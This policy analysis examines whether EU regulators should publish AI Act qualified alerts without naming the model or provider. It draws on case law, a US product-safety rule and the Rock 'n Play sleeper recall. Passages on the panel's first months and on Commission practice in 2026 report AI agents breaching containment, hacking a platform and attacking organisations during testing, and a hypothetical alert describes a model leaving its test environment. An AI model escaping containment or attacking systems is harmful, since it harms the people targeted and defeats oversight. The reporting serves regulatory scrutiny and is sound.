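# Publishing AI risk alerts without naming the model or its provider

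## What a qualified alert is and who proposed publishing it without names

A qualified alert is a formal warning about a specific AI model. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a panel of independent scientists can send one to the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, when the panel suspects that a model poses an EU-wide risk or belongs to the class of models subject to the Act's heaviest obligations. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, and no rule clearly provides for the public to see it.

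The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, proposed in *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that the Commission publish each alert after removing anything that would identify the model or its provider. The Commission would receive the full alert, and the public would be able to read the version without identifying details.

### Who sends an alert and who receives it

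The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however it reaches the market. Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* reproduces this definition. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) gives ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples. The provider is the company or body that develops the model and places it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model, or a product built on it, in its own work, such as a bank that runs its customer chat on someone else's model.

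The AI Office supervises the providers of these models. It is part of the Commission, and in law any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission.

The scientific panel advises the AI Office under Article 68 of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's working rules. It caps the panel at 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. If suitable candidates apply, every member state of the EU and of the associated European Economic Area has one to three nationals on the panel. No expert may work for a provider, or hold a contract with one that could affect their independence. The AI Office runs the panel's Secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, so the office that receives an alert also helps to run the Secretariat that would publish it.

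In its overview of Article 68(3), the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) lists alerting among the panel's tasks, along with helping with methods for evaluating models, advising on how to classify them, and supporting national market surveillance authorities.

### From suspicion to decision

Panel members can start an alert at any time, without a request from the Commission. The Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so alerts they start themselves appear to be unpaid. If at least three members want a hearing to gather evidence from outside parties, the Chair may have the Secretariat organise one. The panel can also seek a provider's internal documents if a third of its members back the member in charge of the task (the rapporteur), but the AI Office may refuse. An alert can therefore rest on tests that anyone could run,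 on documents that only a few experts have seen, or on both.

*Article 90*, in the European Commission's published text, gives two grounds for an alert: reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or reason to suspect that it meets the conditions of Article 51, which defines general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model meets those conditions if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on criteria such as its number of parameters or registered users. Unlike an alert on the first ground, which describes a danger, an alert on the second may describe little more than a model's size and reach, even if no one has found the model doing anything harmful.

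Whichever ground the panel chooses, the alert must give reasons and contain at least three things:

- the point of contact of the model's provider;
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert;
- any other information that the panel considers relevant, including what it gathered on its own initiative.

Because of the first item, the full version always identifies the provider. Article 90 does not separately require the model's name, but the panel probably could not describe the facts to the AI Office without it.

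The panel then votes. Article 18 of the implementing regulation requires a simple majority of the members, which is 31 experts on a panel of 60. The Commission explained this threshold by citing the "possible implications of a qualified alert for a provider". A successful alert goes to the AI Office through a dedicated secure interface, which must also let the panel correct, modify, withdraw and close alerts. Anyone preparing a public version would therefore have to keep track of changes made after the alert was submitted.

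Under Article 19, the AI Office has two weeks to process the alert, starting when it receives the complete alert. If the office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the office receives an answer.

The office can then launch measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit. These measures include demanding documents from the provider, evaluating the model and asking the provider to take corrective steps. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk, which brings duties of risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. If the office decides against measures, it closes the alert. The Act's explanatory preamble states in *Recital 163* that alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but the AI Office has no duty to open one. Article 19 does not require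 the office to explain a closure, even to the panel, although Article 16 requires it to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents.

### What the Institute and the Irish council asked for

The Commission consulted on a draft of the implementing regulation in the autumn of 2024. The Future of Life Institute replied on 15 November with proposed wording. It wanted Article 12, on transparency, to require the Secretariat to publish certain items "without undue delay", including recommendations, opinions and "qualified alerts prepared by the scientific panel", with the alerts "excluding information that would identify a specific general purpose AI model or provider".

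The words "would identify" cover more than a company's name. A release date or a benchmark score can also identify a model, at least in combination with other details, so it would have to be removed too. The Institute did not propose who should remove this information or how anyone should check the result.

The submission gave the same reasons for publishing everything on the list. It said publication would let stakeholders "validate and build upon the panel's systemic risk assessments", which would help AI safety research more broadly. Scrutiny would push the panel to base its alerts on evidence, and would assure civil society, industry and the providers themselves that the assessments were independent "rather than arbitrary". The submission gave no reason for leaving the names out. The most likely reason is fairness, since an alert needs only "reason to suspect" and the provider may turn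 out to have done nothing wrong.

The Institute also proposed that the AI Office publish a summary of its decision on each alert, whether or not it took measures, with due protection for trade secrets and business confidentiality. It argued that news of a planned designation would allow citizens and businesses "to plan accordingly", because so many products depend on these models. This is hard to reconcile with publishing alerts without names, since a business can hardly plan around a designation without knowing which model it concerns. The Institute's wording for the summaries, unlike its wording for the alerts, does not require anyone to remove the name, so a summary could reveal the model whose name had been removed from the alert.

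A week earlier, on 8 November, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, had made a narrower request. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) objected that the draft set no deadlines for the AI Office and provided no public transparency about its decisions. ICCL wanted the Commission to publish, on a dedicated webpage, the office's decisions "to grant or refuse requests from the Panel and the reasons", but did not ask it to publish the alerts themselves. Read strictly, the quoted words cover only requests for documents and information. ICCL may also have meant decisions on whether to act on an alert, since the complaint just before mentions the office's power to make them.

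The Commission adopted the regulation on 7 March 2025. Set against the two submissions, it looks like this:

| Point | Request in November 2024 | Regulation of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote needed for an alert | Future of Life Institute: a simple majority, in place of the draft's qualified majority | Simple majority of the members (Article 18) |
| Time limit for the AI Office | ICCL: a maximum period for handling the panel's requests | Two weeks, for requests and for alerts (Articles 16 and 19) |
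| Publishing alerts | Future of Life Institute: yes, without model or provider | No mention |
| Publishing the AI Office's decisions | Future of Life Institute: a summary after each alert. ICCL: decisions on requests, with reasons | No duty to publish |

The final text matches what the two organisations wanted on voting and speed, whether or not they caused the change, but not what they wanted on publicity. The recitals contain no explanation for the mismatch on publicity.

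### Whether Article 12 already covers alerts

Article 12 of the adopted regulation requires the Secretariat to put online "opinions or recommendations provided in the fulfilment of tasks pursuant to Article 68(3)". The Secretariat may withhold them where publication would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or strategic interests of the Union. Article 12 does not mention qualified alerts, and lawyers could interpret the omission either way.

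One reason to include them is that Article 68(3) of the Act lists alerting the AI Office among the panel's tasks. Article 7 of the regulation also refers to "qualified alerts" and "other tasks of the scientific panel", which suggests that an alert is itself a task. Recital 163 of the Act describes the panel's right to request documents as a way to help it issue alerts, but Article 15 of the regulation allows such requests only for tasks under Article 68(3). The two provisions are consistent only if alerting is one of those tasks. An alert also resembles an opinion in substance, because it is a reasoned view that the experts have adopted by vote.

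However, the EU's legislators gave alerts their own article in the Act, and the Commission gave them a separate chapter in the regulation, with a special majority rule and a secure interface. The regulation's text on hearings refers to tasks under "Article 68(3) and 90", which would be redundant if the tasks under Article 68(3) already included those under Article 90. Alerts also differ from opinions in that they open a file on a particular company rather than give advice. The drafting history is relevant too, but it is weak evidence. The Future of Life Institute had listed alerts separately from opinions and recommendations, and the Commission adopted a list without them. It may have meant to reject the addition, or it may have thought it unnecessary.

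The argument that alerting is an Article 68(3) task is strong, so the dispute depends mainly on what "opinions" means. The narrower reading seems the safer working assumption because the Commission could easily defend it. That reading would still allow a public version, since Article 12 sets out what the Secretariat must publish and does not forbid it to publish more, subject to the confidentiality duties that bind the Commission and the experts. The wider reading would not necessarily produce the anonymous text that the Institute had in mind. A provider's name is not obviously a trade secret, so Article 12 alone might require an alert that includes the name.

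The panel could settle part of this itself, because Article 18 lets it add procedures for alerts to its rules of procedure, which must be public. To add them, it would need the agreement of the Secretariat, and therefore of the AI Office.

### Checking a claim about an unnamed model

Legal questions aside, withholding the model's name makes it harder for outsiders to validate the panel's assessments, as the Institute wanted them to do. Suppose an alert reports that a model broke out of its test environment in 12 out of 100 runs. Outsiders would ordinarily validate that by running the same test on the same model and checking whether they get a similar result. Without the model's name, they can judge only whether the test was sensible and whether the conclusion follows from it. To go further, they would have to test every plausible model, and in doing so they would begin to work out which one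 the panel meant.

Building upon an alert is easier than validating it, because a researcher can search other models for the kind of failure it describes. Both uses depend on detail, but detail also makes a model recognisable. Anyone who prepares a public version therefore has to balance concealing the name against preserving the text's evidential value, which is how far it lets a reader judge whether the risk is real, how serious it is and what to do about it. The Institute's submission does not discuss this trade-off.

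### The panel's first months

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts for a year from August 2025, until its full investigative powers arrived. Article 90 applies only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 90*, but the Commission considered that the AI Office could act on alerts before then. For most of that year, there was no panel to send them. The call for experts closed in September 2025, and the Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

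The panel's first urgent business came from incidents that two AI companies had disclosed themselves. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, how far people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's notice of 25 November, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

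Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, named OpenAI and Anthropic to journalists in Lisbon and admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. None of these accounts mentions a qualified alert, so the case sets no precedent for publishing one.

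Article 8 of the regulation requires the panel's rules of procedure to be public, but they are not on the European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Advisory Forum, a parallel body for industry and civil society, adopted its own rules on 16 November. The Commission's page lists the experts' names, biographies and declarations of interest, but no opinion, recommendation or alert. There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert since its appointment. It may have sent one without announcing it, because neither the panel nor the AI Office has a clear duty to do so.

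## When the law lets a regulator name the company

Before publishing an alert, the publisher has to determine whether the provider's name must be removed, may stay in or must appear. There is no specific EU rule on this for qualified alerts, so the decision depends on general duties of confidentiality, two judgments about competition cases, and the Commission's conduct since it gained enforcement powers in August 2026. On balance, these favour leaving the name out while the suspicion is secret and the provider has had no chance to answer it, but they do not give the provider a lasting right to anonymity.

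### What the Commission and the experts must keep secret

Article 78 of the AI Act binds the Commission and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including the panel. They must handle the information they obtain in a way that protects intellectual property and trade secrets, inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified material. Reputation is not on this list, though a provider could argue that it counts anyway because the list is only illustrative. Even so, Article 78 alone is a weak basis for withholding a name.

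Protecting investigations is the listed interest most likely to justify withholding the name. If the AI Office plans to demand test logs, an alert that names the model would warn the provider in advance. That reason no longer applies once the provider has received the demand.

Trade secrecy is a less promising reason to withhold the name. *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) sets out the three conditions for protection under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive: the information must not be generally known or readily accessible, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A provider's name alone does not qualify, because providers advertise their names. The panel's suspicion of a particular provider may well be secret, but the provider can hardly have taken steps to protect a fact it may not know. But details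 behind the suspicion, such as an unreleased model's architecture or the results of internal tests, can meet all three conditions, and a public version has to omit them even if it names the company.

Article 78 also preserves any existing right or duty of authorities to issue warnings, but it does not create one. The Act's section on supervising general-purpose models contains no power to issue a public warning about a named model. One possible source of that power is the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which requires product safety authorities to publish information that helps protect end users, subject to commercial secrecy. The AI Office acts as such an authority for some products, such as a chatbot that a provider builds on its own model. A danger in the chatbot may therefore be easier to announce by name than the same danger in the underlying model. The European Parliament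 and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, so anyone relying on the exact wording of these provisions should check the consolidated text.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union imposes an older duty. It forbids members of EU institutions and committees, officials and other staff to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies, even after they leave. The EU courts have read this more narrowly than its literal wording, which could cover almost anything the Commission knows about a provider.

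The European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel applies Article 339 to the experts. Article 13 of the regulation also forbids them to disclose confidential information "acquired as part of their work in the scientific panel", and the Commission can dismiss an expert who does. According to the Commission's page on the panel, all of them signed a declaration of confidentiality before starting work. An expert who published a study of a model's failures before joining can presumably go on discussing it, but probably cannot reveal that the panel has voted to send an alert about the same model. Individual members therefore have no safe way to publish an alert themselves, even without the name.

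Under Article 7 of the same regulation, if the panel holds a hearing to gather evidence for an alert, the Commission must publish the "participation and conclusions" on its website. If the hearing was attended by one provider and the people who tested its model, this could reveal the subject of the alert before anyone has edited a public version. To keep anonymity possible, the panel would have to invite several providers or gather its evidence another way.

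### What happens once the Commission opens proceedings

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has applied since 10 August 2026, governs both model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine. It has detailed rules on confidential information but none on publicity, so it neither requires nor forbids the Commission to announce that it has opened a case, publish a decision or name the provider. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its main decisions with the names of the parties.

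Under Article 9, the Commission may not disclose business secrets or other confidential information in documents obtained for such proceedings. It can ask whoever supplied a document to mark the confidential parts, justify each claim, and provide a redacted copy with a short description of every deletion. If the supplier does not respond, the Commission may assume the document contains nothing confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it tells the supplier, who has a week to object. If the supplier objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision setting a disclosure date at least one more week away.

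These steps apply to documents that the Commission obtained for a case it has already opened, so they do not strictly cover an alert that arrives before it opens one. They are still the closest available guide to preparing a public version. Describing each deletion is especially useful because it shows readers what kind of evidence is missing. For example, a drafter could replace a score with "score on a public cybersecurity test", provided that the description does not identify the model.

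A provider may never see the full alert. Under Article 8, it gets no access to the file until the Commission has sent preliminary findings, and even then it cannot see the panel's confidential information, correspondence or internal documents. The Commission can still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. If the Commission published a named alert before sending those findings, the provider would have to defend itself in public without being able to read the supporting evidence.

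In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks justified at first sight. An order to withdraw a widely used model could hardly stay anonymous, because customers would notice that the model was gone.

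### The test for professional secrecy

The EU courts' test comes from *Bank Austria Creditanstalt AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2006), decided by the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court. The Commission had fined a group of Austrian banks for running a cartel, and Bank Austria tried to stop it from publishing the detailed decision. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2003), the court's president saw no urgency and refused the bank's request for an emergency order suspending publication, and the bank later lost the main case too.

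According to the 2006 judgment, professional secrecy protects information only if three things are true:

- only a limited number of people know it;
- its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm to the person who supplied it or to someone else;
- the interests that disclosure would harm objectively deserve protection.

On the last point, a court weighs the interest in secrecy against the public interest in EU institutions working as openly as possible. The judgment also treats publication as the norm, so where no rule orders or forbids it, an institution may publish the acts it adopts unless a secrecy rule prevents it. That helps the Commission, since neither of its two regulations mentions publishing alerts. It helps most with the Commission's own decision on an alert, because outside advisers write the alert itself.

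In an alert, the information to test is the link between a provider and a suspicion. When the panel votes, up to 60 experts and some officials know of that link. The member states learn of it when the AI Board is informed, before any measures are taken, but the number of people who know is still limited. That changes when the provider discloses the problem or a newspaper reports it.

The harm from disclosure depends largely on the reason for the alert. If the panel suspects that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, publishing the name could drive away the provider's customers and investors. If the panel only thinks that the model's training passed the legal threshold for computing power, the damage would probably be small, because providers like to advertise the size of their models. A designation does bring costly duties, however.

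The hardest question is whether the provider's interest deserves protection. The court held that a company fined for breaking competition law has no interest worth protecting in hiding the details of what it did. The provider in an alert has a stronger case for protection, because nobody has found it guilty of anything. But the public also has a stronger claim to know the name, since a cartel decision describes past conduct and an alert may describe a danger to people using the model now. A court could reasonably decide either way, and much would depend on how certain the panel was and whether users could act on the name.

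### Naming a company that cannot defend itself

The closest judgment on unproven accusations is the Court of First Instance's *Pergan Hilfsstoffe für industrielle Prozesse GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (2007). The Commission had fined several makers of organic peroxides, an industrial chemical, for running a cartel. It had dropped its case against Pergan because too much time had passed, but the decision's reasoning still described Pergan as a participant. Pergan could not challenge that description in court because the binding part of the decision did not concern the company. It asked the Commission to remove the passages from the published version, sued when the Commission refused, and won.

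The court relied on the presumption of innocence, under which a final decision cannot find a company liable, or even imply that it is, unless the company has had the usual rights of defence. Findings made without those rights therefore fall under professional secrecy, and the company's interest in its reputation deserves protection.

Much of this applies to alerts. A provider has no right to a hearing before the panel votes. It probably could not challenge the alert in court either, because an alert is only an invitation to the AI Office to act and changes nobody's legal position. An alert published with the provider's name would still carry weight, since a majority of the panel would have backed it. The parallel is closest when the AI Office closes an alert without taking measures, because the provider then stands accused in a public document and no later decision will clear it or give it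 anything to appeal against.

But *Pergan* concerned a finding of illegal conduct at the end of a case. An alert comes at the start and need not accuse anyone of breaking the law, since a model can be dangerous even if its provider has met every obligation. The Commission also names companies early in other kinds of cases. When it opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023, it published the name and said that this did not prejudge the outcome. So *Pergan* cannot mean that regulators must withhold the name of every company under suspicion.

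The judgment affects how an alert should be worded as well as whether it can name the provider. "The model left its test environment in 12 of 100 runs" is a factual claim that the provider can check and dispute, while "The provider failed to control its model" comes close to a verdict. If the Commission wants to publish a named alert, it should keep to factual claims like the first, give the provider a chance to respond, and print the response. If it cannot do all three, it should remove the name.

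### Where EU law favours or requires naming

The EU's general food regulation of 2002 requires authorities to inform the public when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that a food may endanger health, and to identify the food as fully as possible. That threshold is close to the "reason to suspect" that justifies an alert under the AI Act.

Bavarian authorities publicly named a company whose game meat was unfit to eat but not shown to be harmful to health. In *Berger* (C-636/11, 2013), the Court of Justice held that EU law allowed national rules permitting authorities to name both the food and the business in such cases. Naming a company before a final ruling on its conduct can therefore be lawful, even without proof of a health risk.

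The comparison is limited because the Bavarian authorities had a law that expressly let them inform the public, while the panel has no such law and the Commission has at best the general powers described above. *Berger* is therefore a better argument for adding a power to name models than for claiming that one already exists. A named model can also be harder to stop using than a named food, because a hospital that has built the model into its software may need months to replace it.

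The AI Act requires naming in one situation. Under Article 52, the Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. If an alert leads the Commission to designate a model, it must add the model's name to the list. The list need not mention the alert, but readers may link the model to the alert if the alert's public version appeared shortly before the listing.

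### When someone asks for the alert

The Commission does not fully control whether an alert becomes public. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to access documents held by the EU institutions, including those received from others. This covers an alert in the AI Office's files. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. A successful request could therefore produce something close to the anonymous alert that the Future of Life Institute asked for, without any change to the rules on the panel.

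The law is less clear on how closely the Commission must examine a request. In *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), an Austrian consumer association asked for a very large case file, and the Commission refused to release any of it. The Court of First Instance held that the Commission must in principle examine the requested documents concretely and individually. The Court of Justice has since let the Commission presume that certain kinds of investigation file, including cartel files, are confidential as a whole. If the courts extended that presumption to files under the AI Act, a requester would have to show why a particular alert should be an exception.

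Anyone preparing a public version should plan for such a request from the start. If the Commission later releases a second redacted copy, readers can compare the two and may find details in one that were removed from the other.

### The American rule on identifiable manufacturers

US law treats naming a company mainly as a matter of procedure. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act governs what the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for hazards in household goods, may tell the public about a manufacturer. It applies when the public could readily identify the manufacturer from a product's description, even if the description doesn't name it.

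The test in the agency's regulations is whether a reasonable person without specialised expertise could identify the manufacturer from the information itself, which is a fairly lenient standard. An AI alert that gave a benchmark score but no name might fall outside section 6(b) because most people could not trace the score, even though a researcher could do so in minutes. The Institute's phrase "would identify" is not limited to what an ordinary reader could work out.

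Where section 6(b) applies, the agency must send the manufacturer a summary of the information at least 15 days before disclosing it and give the manufacturer a chance to comment. The agency must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that disclosing it is fair in the circumstances and serves the purposes of the Act. If the manufacturer says the information is inaccurate and the agency disagrees, the agency must give at least five days' warning before it publishes, and the manufacturer can ask a court to block publication. Congress halved both notice periods in 2008. If the agency publishes something inaccurate or misleading, it must retract it in a similar manner.

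The agency can shorten the notice period if it publishes a finding that public health and safety require it. The notice and accuracy rules also do not apply to imminent hazards, to products that the agency has reasonable cause to believe break a safety rule, or to information released during certain legal proceedings. Reports that companies file about their own products get stronger protection. The agency generally cannot release them unless it has issued a complaint, accepted a settlement, obtained the company's consent or found that public safety requires disclosure. The Supreme Court held in *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania* in 1980 that section 6(b) also applies when the agency releases information in response to a freedom of information request.

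Critics say section 6(b) delays warnings, and they often cite an infant sleeper linked to deaths. The Sunshine in Product Safety Act, introduced in 2021, would have repealed the section, but Congress did not pass it.

The EU could borrow the notice, the accuracy check and the duty to retract without adopting the rest. The timing would need thought, because even a 15-day notice sent on the day the alert arrived would run past the AI Office's two-week deadline.

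### The Commission's practice in 2026

The Commission has already had to decide whether to name AI companies, though in connection with requests for information rather than alerts. On 31 July 2026, its officials openly discussed the OpenAI and Anthropic hacking incidents, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Both companies had briefed the Commission privately before the incidents became public.

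In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests under the Act. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. At a briefing on 1 September, the Commission confirmed the number but did not name the companies or their countries, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Its spokesperson also said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents.

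Some of these companies may not have had to answer questions about safety. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to the more than 30 companies, which had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The other contained the safety questions, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. If this account is right, a list of the 30 would mostly have named companies suspected of inadequate documentation, but many readers would have taken it for a list of dangerous models.

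The Commission stayed silent about OpenAI and Anthropic for about six weeks. On 9 October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) quoted Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that both had received requests, along with several Chinese companies that the report did not name. In November she told reporters that other companies had also had incidents, according to ECO, which did not name them. On 25 November, the European Commission named both OpenAI and Anthropic in a notice on its official website and listed its questions: every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

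The pattern fits the *Bank Austria* test, although the Commission did not explain its choices in those terms. It named two companies whose incidents were already public knowledge and said little about the rest. An alert would be more damaging than a request for information, which a company can receive without being suspected of much. If the Commission kept most recipients of requests anonymous, it would have trouble justifying naming a provider in an alert about an incident that was not already public.

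### Which form of publication the law supports

The table gives a cautious reading for each situation. When more than one row applies, trade secrets and security-sensitive details are always withheld.

| Legal situation | The name | Form of publication |
|---|---|---|
| The suspicion is secret and the provider has not had a chance to answer it | Withhold | Public version without direct or indirect identifiers |
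| The AI Office has closed the alert without taking measures | Withhold, unless the provider agrees to publication | Public version that also reports the closure |
| The provider has disclosed the problem itself | May appear | Named version that presents the alert as a suspicion and includes the provider's response |
| The danger is urgent and the Commission has a legal power to act | May appear | Short named warning or order from the Commission, with as much notice to the provider as time allows |
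| The Commission has designated the model as one with systemic risk | Must appear on the public list | List entry; the alert can stay unnamed |
| The Commission has fined the provider after hearing its defence | May appear | Published decision with confidential passages removed |
| Someone has requested the alert under Regulation 1049/2001 | Depends on the exceptions | Every part that no exception covers |

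## What readers lose without the name, and what naming costs

In most early cases the law allows the Commission to leave a provider's name out of a published alert, and in some it probably requires the Commission to do so. How much readers lose depends on what they want to do with the alert. A researcher looking for new kinds of failure may not need the name, but a bank deciding whether to change its supplier can do little without it.

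### Four uses of an alert

Readers can use an alert to repeat the test, protect themselves, learn about the general risk, or hold the provider to account.

Outsiders who want to repeat the test have to guess which model to run it on, so they can confirm an unnamed alert more easily than they can refute it. If they find a model that fails in the way the panel described, they have good evidence that the danger is real, even if the panel meant a different model. But they learn little if every model they try passes, since the panel may have meant one they left out, or an older version of one they tested. The panel is also less likely to find out when it has made a mistake, unless other experts can read the full version.

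Omitting the name interferes least with learning about the general risk, because developers can still check their own models for the same failure. But they will have more trouble judging how common the problem is, because a failure in a small model from an inexperienced company may mean little for the rest of the industry.

Without the model's name, readers can protect themselves only if the same advice suits all of them. Advice not to let an AI agent make payments without a spending limit is useful to every deployer, whichever model it has bought. But readers can't follow advice to stop using a model unless they know which model it is.

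Leaving out the name removes most accountability. The AI Office knows the name and can investigate, but investors cannot ask the provider's directors what they knew, and nobody outside the office can tell whether it treated the company leniently. Readers also cannot see whether two alerts concern the same provider. The panel could give each provider a code letter, but every new alert under the same letter would make that provider easier to identify.

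### When a deployer should switch

Arithmetic shows how much protection depends on the name. Suppose a company runs its customer service on one provider's model, and the panel publishes an alert that is 60% likely to be right. If the alert is right and concerns this company's model, the company will lose €1 million. Moving to another model costs €100,000, so the company should switch if its expected loss is greater than that.

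If the alert names the model, the expected loss is 60% of €1 million, or €600,000, and the company switches. If the alert doesn't name the model and could equally concern any of 12 providers, the chance that it is both right and about this company's provider is 60% divided by 12, or 5%. The expected loss falls to €50,000, half the cost of switching, so the company stays. Customers of the other 11 providers make the same calculation, so nobody switches, even though customers of the provider the alert concerns should.

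In general, a deployer should switch if *pL/n* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the alert is right, *L* the possible loss, *n* the number of equally likely providers and *C* the cost of switching. With these figures, deployers switch only if there are fewer than six possible providers. If each of the 12 providers has one such customer, the 12 customers together face an expected loss of €600,000. If the alert named the provider, its customer could avoid that whole loss by spending €100,000 to switch, so the name is worth €500,000 to the group.

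The example makes unnamed alerts look more useful than they are, because it assumes the company has a safe alternative. If the company moves to another of the 12 providers, it spends €100,000 and still faces a 5% risk. To avoid that risk, it would have to find a provider outside the 12 or stop using AI for the task.

However, deployers have options besides switching models or doing nothing. If the alert describes the test well enough, the company can run it on its own model. There is a 5% chance that a perfectly reliable test would reveal the failure, and the company would then spend €100,000 to avoid losing €1 million. The test is therefore worth up to €45,000, which is 5% of the €900,000 saved. A spending limit that costs €10,000 and halves the possible loss is also worthwhile, because it saves €25,000 on average even when nobody knows which model is at fault.

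An alert that includes a usable test and practical precautions can restore much of the protection that readers lose when it omits the name. But anyone else can use the same test to search for the model.

Real deployers will not treat all 12 providers as equally likely either. If a company believes, because of a rumour, that there is a one in five chance the alert concerns its provider, its expected loss rises to €120,000 and it should leave that provider, though the rumour may be wrong.

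### The infant sleeper

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) once issued a warning about the Rock 'n Play infant sleeper without naming it, although the agency had already linked the product to 17 deaths. The sleeper held babies at a 30-degree angle. Fisher-Price launched it in 2009 and sold about 4.7 million. The main account is the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report based on company documents and interviews.

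| Date | Event | Deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Fisher-Price reports to CPSC in private | 14 by the company's count, 17 by CPSC's |
| 31 May 2018 | CPSC warns about inclined sleepers in general | No number published |
| Early 2019 | CPSC accidentally sends Consumer Reports data that include product names | At least 29, by Consumer Reports' count |
| 5 April 2019 | CPSC publishes a warning that names the Rock 'n Play | 10 since 2015, all babies who had rolled over |
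| 12 April 2019 | Fisher-Price recalls the product | Over 30 |
| June 2021 | The committee's staff publish their report | More than 50 |

Section 6(b), the American rule on naming manufacturers, kept the Rock 'n Play's name out of a 2018 warning about inclined sleepers. CPSC (2018) disclosed that babies had died after rolling over in inclined sleepers, and urged parents to use the restraints and to stop using the product once a baby could roll over. But the warning began by listing inclined sleepers among the safe places for a baby to sleep. It also told parents to check CPSC's website for recalls, where Rock 'n Play owners would have found none over these deaths.

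Ten months later, on 1 April 2019, the magazine Consumer Reports asked CPSC to comment on its findings from injury and death data that CPSC had given it. CPSC had forgotten to remove the names, and the magazine had refused CPSC's request to destroy or return the documents, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Who Does the CPSC Protect?*. Also on 1 April, CPSC sent Fisher-Price a draft warning that named the product, with 24 hours to respond instead of the usual 15 days. Fisher-Price offered a recall on 4 April, at first proposing only to stop sales and send owners a new warning label. CPSC held out for a remedy that included refunds.

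The leak was one of several causes. A CPSC official told the committee's staff that the agency had also received more reports of deaths and early results from a study it had commissioned on inclined sleeping. The staff nevertheless concluded that neither CPSC nor Fisher-Price had been planning a recall before the magazine got in touch. The staff had a reason to stress the leak, because they were arguing for the repeal of section 6(b), but the dates support their conclusion.

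The counts reflect when people learned of the deaths, some of which had happened years earlier, so the difference between 17 and "over 30" doesn't measure how many deaths the missing name caused. Consumer Reports later found at least 19 more Rock 'n Play deaths that happened before the recall but were missing from CPSC's count. Nobody has established how many babies would have lived if CPSC had named the product in May 2018.

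The first warning also had flaws unrelated to the missing name. CPSC issued a much better one later in 2019, again without naming a company, as Good Morning America reported. It told parents not to use any inclined sleeper, including those that hadn't been recalled, so they could follow the advice without knowing a brand. By then CPSC had evidence against the whole category, because a study it commissioned had found none of the tested products safe for sleep. An AI alert could also give useful advice without naming a model if the danger came from a practice common to many models, such as giving agents unrestricted internet access.

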